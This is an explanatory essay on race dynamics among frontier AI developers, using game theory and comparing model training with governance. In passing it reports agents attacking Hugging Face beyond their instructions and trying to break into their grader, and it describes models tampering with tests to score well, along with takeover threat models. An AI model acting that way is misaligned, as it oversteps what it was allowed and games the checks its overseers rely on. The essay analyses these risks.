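# Coordination failures between AI developers: what model training can fix and what needs institutions

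## Frontier developers, model training and governance: the basics

A coordination failure is an outcome that no party can improve for itself by acting alone, even though all of them would prefer another outcome they could reach together. In artificial intelligence, the main worry is that the companies and states building the most capable systems may each move faster than any of them thinks safe, because each expects the others to do the same. Some proposed remedies train AI systems to behave better, while others use laws, inspections and agreements to govern the people who build and run them. Judging what either kind can achieve requires knowing who the builders are, how they train models, and a little game theory.

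### Who builds frontier AI, and for what prizes

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. A general model can write, program, analyse and do many other tasks. In late 2026 three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. On 18 November each had one model in the top three of a widely used ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

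Which companies below them count as frontier developers is a matter of judgement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the four biggest laboratories, whose leaders all endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks SpaceXAI's Grok and Meta's Llama matter little in the market. Meta is still releasing models, though. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists it among four American companies that together launched 12 large models in the six weeks to 18 November.

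The strongest Chinese developers, among them Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are some way behind the leading American companies. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and the leading Claude model at 58. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at six to seven months. The gaps among the American companies are smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that they are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The exact membership of the leading group matters less for what follows than how few developers are in it and how close together they are, since any of them can lose its place through a delay of a few months.

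Developers compete most visibly for revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, though the two companies have counted revenue differently, so the gap is approximate. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

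Developers also compete for investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November and an accompanying private share sale raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Pejic, a commentator on technology finance, claims that in this industry more cash often improves model quality roughly in proportion, but he offers no measurement. If he is even half right, a developer with a lead would tend to keep it, because a better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the computing capacity for the next model. A developer that slows down would then risk losing funding for later models as well as immediate sales.

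Competition for staff can sometimes push developers towards caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm, but the mechanism is plausible. Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a "race to the bottom".

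Another prize is national advantage, which brings governments into the competition. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", so no particular lead would be enough.

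### How developers train a model, and whom it is aligned to

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process that sets the weights.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it repeatedly predict which fragment comes next. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The resulting model is capable but undirected, and will continue a threatening letter as fluently as a recipe.

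Next the developer shapes how the model behaves. People write examples of good answers, and the model is trained to imitate them. People or other models also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The model also attempts tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and an automatic grader scores the attempts. Training then makes whatever scored well more likely. But a model that tampers with the tests so that broken software passes can score as well as one that fixes the fault, and training will then strengthen the tampering.

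"Model training" here means shaping a model's dispositions through data, feedback and reward, including training for alignment. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) describes alignment as the idea that AI should be harmless and act in line with human values and intent. That definition is adequate for most purposes, but it doesn't specify which humans. The people with a stake in a model's behavior include its user, the developer that trained it, everyone else affected by the results, and often a business that has built a product on it. Most of the time they want the same thing, so the question doesn't arise.

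Calling a model "aligned" without saying to whom tells us very little about whether its developer will race its competitors. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks a model to help build its successor in half the time. A model aligned to the engineer and the employer would do the job well, while one aligned to the public at large might have grounds to decline if the public would rather the successor came later. But the developer does the training, and it has little reason to train a model to refuse its own orders.

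### Training, other technical safety work, and governance

In the same November essay, Amodei argues that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developers are willing, or obliged, to refrain from using it if there are signs of trouble. These are three different kinds of work and are worth treating separately.

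Model training changes the model, for example by rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish a task instead of faking a result.

Technical safety work includes model training as well as interpretability, testing, security and tools for verification. Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is doing what it promised. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal calculations, and it helps people learn more about a model without changing it. For example, a researcher might use it to find out whether a model that gives a reassuring answer has internally computed a different one.

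Governance architecture consists of the standing rules, bodies, inspections, penalties and agreements that determine what developers or AI agents may do and what happens if they break the rules. An example is a legal duty to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has accepted such evaluators voluntarily, which is a weak form of governance because a company can usually withdraw a promise it made alone. Amodei later outlined legislation that would be stronger. It would include embedded evaluators among its principles and, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would give government the authority to block models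 that testers find unsafe.

The categories depend on each other. Evaluators need tests to run, and technical researchers have to invent them. Building a verification tool is technical work even if the tool's only use is to police a treaty, while the duty to submit to it is governance. Governance differs from the other categories because it acts on the people who make decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who does not trust Amodei or the industry to police itself, argues that regulation creates incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, so nothing about the direction of AI is inevitable.

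### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory offers a compact way to describe incentives of this sort. Take two bakers on the same street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The bakers are the *players*, the parties whose choices affect the result. Each has two *choices*, to open or to close. A *payoff* is how much a player values an outcome with everything counted, so here it covers both the takings and the lost day of rest. Sunday opening brings the street few extra customers; mostly it moves them from one shop to the other. Some invented numbers, with baker A's payoff first in each pair:

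| | B closes on Sunday | B opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes on Sunday** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A opens on Sunday** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

A does better by opening, whether B closes (12 against 10) or opens (8 against 6). B faces the same payoffs, so both open and each gets 8. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The bakers are in a coordination failure because both would prefer to be closed together, at 10 each, but whichever of them closes alone drops to 6.

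This pattern is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does. People disagree about which game better describes an AI race.

The bakers' problem has more than one solution. The town could impose a fine of 3 on any baker who opens on Sunday. Opening alone would then be worth 9 and opening together 5, so each baker would do better to close whatever the other did. Nobody would ever pay the fine, and the bakers' tastes would not change. Alternatively, both bakers could come to value a free Sunday 3 more than before. Closing would then be worth 13 if the other baker closed and 9 if the other opened, while opening would still be worth 12 and 8, so both would close without a fine.

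But if only A has the change of heart, A closes, B stays open, and B's payoff rises from 8 to 12. Reforming one shop has mainly helped the other. Better ovens in both shops wouldn't solve the Sunday problem either, if they improved the bread but left these payoffs unchanged.

### Two levels at which coordination can fail

In the game between frontier developers, the players are companies and states. They choose how fast to build and how long to test, and their payoffs are the prizes described above, less whatever harm they expect to suffer themselves. The AI model is closer to a product than a player at this level. Training it better helps only as far as it changes what developers stand to gain or lose. It can do this, for instance, by lowering the safety tax, which is the speed, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer.

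The other level of coordination failure is among the AI agents that developers and their customers deploy. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software on someone's behalf. Suppose a clinic releases its appointments online at eight each morning, and a thousand patients each tell an agent to get the earliest one. Each agent reloads the page every second, because an agent that waited would lose its place to the others. The load crashes the page, and nobody gets an appointment. Every agent is honest, follows its instructions and breaks no rule, so an inspector who tested any one of them alone would find nothing wrong with it.

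In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the best-known agent incident of the year. According to Amodei's September essay, the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He calls this misalignment. It wasn't a coordination failure, since the agents cooperated effectively with each other, and it isn't evidence of what happens when well-behaved agents interact.

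Training looks more promising at the agent level, because there it shapes the dispositions of the agents that act. A developer could train its agents to reload the page once a minute. But patients choose their agents, and if a competitor's agent reloads every second and gets the appointment, some patients will switch. The developer that trained for restraint then loses customers, as baker A did, and the failure among agents becomes a failure among developers. The clinic could instead take requests all morning and draw lots at noon. Nobody would gain anything by reloading, and no one would have to retrain an agent.

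The question for each failure, at either level, is whether people can remove it by changing the model, or only by changing the situation of those who build or run it. Their situation means the rules they face, what they can find out about each other, and what they gain or lose by each choice. A change removes a failure only if it leads to a better outcome that no party would gain by abandoning alone.

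## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: what kind of game an AI race is

Two rivals in a race may need someone to punish cheating, or they may only need to know what the other is doing. This depends on how each ranks four outcomes, which game theorists label with letters. R (the reward) is what each gets when both hold back. T (the temptation) is what one gets by racing while the other holds back. P (the punishment) is what each gets when both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what one gets by holding back alone. For the two bakers, T was 12, R was 10, P was 8 and S was 6.

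| Game | Order of payoffs | What two self-interested parties do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race, though both would rather hold back together |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and both prefer that to holding back together |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both hold back, whatever each expects of the other |

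A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement, like the bakers' fine, because even a party that fully trusts the other gains by racing. In a stag hunt, a party that trusts the other has no wish to cheat. The parties need assurance, and an inspector who can only report what he sees may be enough to provide it. In a deadlock, both parties prefer racing to mutual restraint, so the race isn't a coordination failure from their point of view, though outsiders may have good reason to stop it. In harmony, each party would hold back even if the other raced, so it needs at most to work out its own interests.

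The same technology can create more than one of these games. The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen illustrates this with nuclear weapons in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its sole owner take 2 from the other side. A side that builds alone gains 1, but if both build, each side loses 1 and gains nothing, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire is a stag hunt if the victim can always hit back. Striking first then yields −2, while mutual restraint yields 0, so neither side wants to start. But a side that expects an attack does better to strike as well (−4) than to wait (−5), because its strike weakens the enemy's.

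The commentator Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen quotes, thinks the nuclear comparison fails for AI because building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A country that abstains has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds one in secret. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Papenhausen replies that a country can be deterred by the risk from its own superintelligence, which may escape its control and ruin both sides.

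Others had doubted before Papenhausen that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a race between states a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that even a selfish racer clearly benefits from going fast. Papenhausen's version is the easiest to break into parts and test.

### The threshold between dilemma and stag hunt

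In Papenhausen's model, two parties each choose whether to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and both parties get the doom payoff, D. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other gets L for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the winner again loses control with probability q. Papenhausen also sets L equal to −W, so the loser loses as much as the winner gains.

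The four payoffs are then:

- both pause: R = 0
- build while the rival pauses: T = (1 − q)W + qD
- both build: P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD, which is just qD when L = −W
- pause while the rival builds: S = (1 − q)L + qD

P is higher than S for any q below 1. Once the rival is building, the danger is q whatever a party does, so it does better by competing for the prize. The type of game therefore depends on whether T is above or below 0. T crosses 0 at q* = W/(W + |D|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it.

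Take W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10%, and the formulas give these payoffs on either side of it:

| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival pauses (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pause while the rival builds (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, a party that knows its rival will pause still gains 0.5 by building, so a mutual pause is unstable. A penalty of more than 0.5 on whoever builds would make it stable, and a penalty of more than 0.95 would make pausing the better choice even if the rival builds. But the penalty has to be imposed before the race is over, because afterwards there may be nobody strong enough to enforce it against the winner. At a 20% risk, no penalty is needed, because a party that breaks the pause ends up worse off by 1.

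The threshold falls as the ratio of D to W rises. If doom is as bad as winning is good, q* is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. If doom is 99 times as bad, q* is 1%. Papenhausen calls the ninefold ratio conservative, since doom implies the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. He notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more. He concludes that, by the developers' own estimates, game theory should allow an agreement with China, though he makes no claim about whether politics would.

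### How sure a party must be of its rival

A stag hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and we can't tell from the threshold alone which one the parties will reach. We also need to know how confident each party must be that the other will pause. Papenhausen says the hard part is verification and assurance, and a little further arithmetic on his model shows how hard that is.

Let r be the probability that the rival pauses. At q = 0.2, a party that pauses gets 0 if the rival also pauses and −2.6 if the rival builds, for an average of −2.6(1 − r). A party that builds gets an average of −1.0r − 1.8(1 − r). The two averages are equal when r = 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, and pausing is better when r is higher. In general, with L = −W, this threshold is (1 − q)W divided by q|D|, the expected prize divided by the expected harm.

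If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a party that puts the risk at exactly 10% should pause only if it is certain that its rival will pause too. At q = 0.11, the required confidence falls to about 90%. This makes Papenhausen's conclusion more fragile than it looks. An agreement is feasible at a risk just above 10%, but any serious suspicion of a secret project would be enough to break it. Below a risk of about 18%, a party that thinks its rival is as likely as not to pause should build. Pausing is much easier to justify if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, since the required confidence at a 10% risk is then only 9%.

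The more rivals a developer has, the less sure it can be that all of them will pause. If four rivals each have an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

### Which assumptions carry the result

As Papenhausen notes, q* doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so Ash's fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt into a dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more trust the stag hunt requires. With W still at 1, D at −9 and q at 0.2, the confidence a party needs before pausing rises from 44% to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. It falls to 29% if the loser ends up no worse off than if nobody had built. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation can therefore agree that it is in a stag hunt and still sensibly race.

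A mild defeat also changes the game when the risk is low. With L = 0, one side's gain is no longer the other's loss, so two racers can expect to gain on average. Below a risk of about 5.3%, both would rather race together than pause together, which makes the game a deadlock. This may be realistic for two companies in the same country, whose leaders could live comfortably in a world the other had won. If so, and if they think the danger is that small, there is no coordination failure between them to fix, and any harm from their race falls on other people.

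Unequal odds of winning can produce a deadlock for one side only. Suppose one party would win a mutual race 80% of the time, the risk is 5%, and L is again −1. The favourite expects 0.12 from a mutual race, compared with 0 from a mutual pause. The underdog expects −1.02 from the race, so it would gladly agree to a pause. The favourite has no reason to agree, however good the inspectors are, unless it is compensated or comes to think the risk is higher than about 6%.

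The parties also have to roughly agree about q. If one thinks the risk is 20% and the other 5%, the optimist will build whatever its rival does. The pessimist then compares −1.8 for joining the race with −2.6 for staying out, and builds as well. Yet each, on its own estimate, would prefer a mutual pause to both building. One confident rival is therefore enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Reassuring the optimist about the pessimist's intentions won't help, because the optimist isn't racing out of fear.

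People differ in how bad they consider doom relative to winning the race. A commenter on the post observed that for an individual leader, building superintelligence fast could be the difference between dying of old age and living approximately forever. Papenhausen answered that government decision-makers mostly don't think this way but that the heads of AI companies "very well might". A chief executive who gave eternal life and doom equal weight would face a threshold of 50%, and would be in a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below it. People outside the race share fully in the doom and perhaps only a little in the winnings, so they can reasonably want a pause at risks where every racer prefers to go on. Showing that the race is bad for humanity therefore isn't enough to establish which game the racers are in, because that depends on how they themselves value the outcomes.

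Finally, Papenhausen assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence can suppress or forestall all the others. If a loser's runaway AI can also destroy everyone, joining a race adds to the danger. Suppose each racer's AI escapes control independently with probability q, and any escape is fatal. At q = 0.2, two racers then face a 36% chance of doom instead of 20%. Joining a rival's race is worth −3.24 and staying out −2.6, so each party pauses whatever the other does, and the game is harmony. With these numbers, harmony begins at a risk of about 11%, and the stag hunt range narrows to between 10% and 11%. In the original model, harmony appears only if doom is certain.

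This last assumption is probably the hardest to judge, because it depends on how fast the first superintelligence could act against the second, and no one has built a superintelligence yet.

### A RAND model that contains both games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) might seem from its title to take the other side. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at RAND, an American research organisation, model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country can proceed at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In their model, neither country can choose to stop, and exactly one will get AGI. The countries choose once and simultaneously, and they agree about the benefits and the risks.

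The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

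Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, so the gain from accelerating alone is 1.8. If c is 1, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 7.8 by accelerating and 7 by holding back, so the pact fails. If c is 3, it gets 5.8 by accelerating and still gets 7 by holding back, so the pact can hold. The level of trust it needs in its rival is again the gain divided by the cost, here 1.8/3, or 60%.

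RAND and Papenhausen agree on the shape of the problem, and whether to call it a prisoner's dilemma depends on magnitudes that neither has measured. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe the advantage of being first outweighs the danger, and can cooperate if both come to believe the reverse. They add that even then, cooperation needs reliable ways to share information and verify what the other country is doing. This is because in every version of the game they analyse, including those in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will.

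Two of their assumptions narrow the range of possible games. The first is that mutual acceleration always leaves both countries worse off than the mutual baseline by exactly c, so deadlock can't arise unless the cost of haste is negative. The second is that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which removes the main reason to hold back when a rival doesn't. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of the model. In the example above, if the second country's haste added more than 1.8 to the shared cost, each country would do better to keep to the baseline whatever the other did, and the game would be harmony.

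### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the rivals are evenly matched. In this May preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, a frontrunner state and a laggard state can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. The 15% is the authors' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. A safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if it doesn't.

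One analysis divides AI races between two states into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, as in a stag hunt, both would pause if each could count on the other to do the same. In Preemption, which includes prisoner's dilemmas, both race. In Subversion, which is new, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in their appendix give the boundaries. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, suppose speed matters enough that racing against a pauser raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is Trust, and above that each state pauses whatever the other does. Papenhausen's result is similar. With both models on the same scale, where a mutual pause is worth 0, winning 1 and losing −1, the stag hunt begins here when catastrophe is about 4.2 times as bad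 as winning is good. In Papenhausen's model, at the same 15% risk, the figure is 5.7.

Subversion appears once one state has a long lead. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both states race or both pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it does best to pause even while the laggard races. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62%, but any win it gets is safe. The laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%, so it keeps racing. Reassuring the frontrunner would not help, because it has already paused. A mutual pause would require changing the laggard's payoffs.

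The model's "moratorium," though, is closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully than to an agreement not to develop it. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before and no risk of catastrophe. This assumes that enough care eliminates the danger. It also rules out a deadlock, because neither state loses anything when both pause. Roussel and colleagues also describe one of their variables as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and report that more of it makes pausing more attractive. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so the variable actually measures how little a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

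They accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because states increasingly perceive a high cost of losing control. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't establish that C has risen, because C is measured relative to the value of winning, which may also have risen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen also quotes, argued in 2024 that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake.

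Good alignment training is supposed to lower q, the risk of doom, but lowering q can also make a pause harder to sustain. In Papenhausen's model, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, cutting the risk from 20% to 5% improves the payoff of a mutual race from −1.80 to −0.45. It also turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause that trust alone could have sustained now needs enforcement.

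## The argument that developers are caught in a coordination failure

The models so far begin with assumed payoffs. To show that real developers face payoffs like these, people usually rely on five premises:

1. Speed trades off against safety.
2. Being ahead pays.
3. The harm from a disaster falls on everyone, rival developers included.
4. A developer that slows down alone loses ground and barely lowers the risk.
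5. All the developers would prefer joint restraint to the race.

If safety work slows developers down and faster development is rewarded, each developer has a reason to neglect safety. Because others share the harm, each also has too little reason to be careful. If a developer that holds back alone falls behind and achieves nothing, none of them can leave the race on its own. The fifth premise is needed to rule out a deadlock, in which the developers prefer the race to mutual restraint.

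Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early full statement of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They describe a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all of them invested properly in safety, but each believes it will do better by not investing, given what it expects the others to do. The textbook condition is stricter, because it requires that cutting corners be better for each company *whatever* the others do. Their version therefore covers a stag hunt in which companies don't trust each other to invest, as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

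*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, uses the stricter condition and concludes that AI development meets it. If the developers are in a stag hunt, Dasdan's diagnosis is wrong, but the diagnosis by Askell and her colleagues can still be right.

### Safety work takes time from capabilities work

A careful developer has to curate data, test its systems, study their likely effects on society and sometimes delay a release. Askell and colleagues add that it may also have to sell a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or give up a lucrative one, such as facial recognition that governments could abuse. Safety work slows development if the money and staff it uses could have gone into building faster.

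In 2026, two developers put safety work ahead of some capabilities work. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to compliance, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for part of September while it repaired the barriers meant to contain them.

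The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give another reason, unrelated to budgets. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, each generation of models is the newest for half as long. Researchers then have half as much time to study it, and to use it in their own safety work, before a more powerful one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous. That knowledge is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it finds a danger.

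One objection is that faster progress helps safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that this was true in the past. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei was already running a developer in 2023, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether a pause would have been useful then. But it seems right that the value of a delay depends on whether researchers can learn anything during it.

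The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the danger comes mainly from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so a shorter wait could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors, warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. Kreps may be right about miscalculation between states, but a shorter wait also leaves less time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better models do little to speed those up.

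### What a seven-week lead is worth

The first company to develop a technology can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware and talent. But later companies can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and some economists think arriving later is often better. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI, and they present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which that advantage is at least moderate.

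Since 2024, no developer has led in AI capabilities for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder reports that between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, at just over three months.

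A lead this short seems to be worth little, because few large customers could move their business in seven weeks, and they would have little reason to if another model were about to overtake the leading one. But close competition makes any delay more dangerous. Askell and colleagues expect a front-runner with a close rival to gain more from cutting corners than one with a comfortable lead.

Suppose a rival's next release date is fixed. A developer that delays its own model by six weeks then loses six weeks in the lead, whether the model would have led for a year or for seven weeks. After the delay, the model that would have led for a year still leads for 46 weeks, and the other leads for one. If the second developer delays by eight weeks, its model never leads.

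The effect of short leads depends on what customers and investors reward. If they reward being first, short leads make the race more intense. If they mostly reward staying within a few months of first place, a developer can withstand a delay of several weeks but not one of a year. The second case fits the market better, since several companies have sold a great deal without holding the lead for long. The argument's premise would then be that falling far behind is ruinous. This is weaker than the claim that being first is rewarded, but it still gives every developer a reason to keep pace.

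The companies spend as though their competitive position matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). This is good evidence that developers believe being ahead is valuable, though they could all be overestimating how valuable it is.

Some advocates of racing think the first developer to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. They suggest that an AI at capability level 30 might allow its owner to dominate rivals at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. A wide gap is also hard to keep, because competitors can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum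 put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to stop the most capable state thieves. A state that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

The lead has changed often, which supports these doubts, but that pattern may not continue. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. If the developer with the best model gets the most help, leads could lengthen again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to this kind of scenario that runaway acceleration would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human would have the decisive advantage.

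### Harm to outsiders and harm to rivals

Askell and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in safety when some of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers. Their example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation and lawsuits make those companies pay for dangerous products.

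Lawsuits work less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would exceed the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing, the largest in history according to UA.News.

The third premise requires that the harm reach developers as well as outsiders, though harm to outsiders alone is a good reason to regulate AI. An AI that escaped human control would harm all the developers, and so would a nuclear war. But if one company or state used an obedient AI to dominate the rest, it would gain from what was a disaster for everyone else, so the fear of this outcome gives rivals a reason to race.

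Whether a harm is shared also matters for what model training can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI could seize power. People could misuse an aligned one. A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Rapid changes could overwhelm one social system after another, or people could gradually hand over power to AIs that each do as they are told. Aligning every frontier model would directly eliminate only the risk of a misaligned AI seizing power. In their view, whether the others happen depends at least partly on political and social responses.

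In smaller accidents, much of the harm falls on the company that caused them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer has selfish reasons to avoid that kind of embarrassment, even if its rivals are reckless. The premise that rivals share the harm is most plausible for the largest disasters, which no developer has yet caused.

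### Can one developer slow down alone?

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing training and deployment if its models became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, issued on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

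Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals didn't match them, but it now starts with looser ones and will add to them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place and promised to try to match any competitor's more effective measures if the cost was similar.

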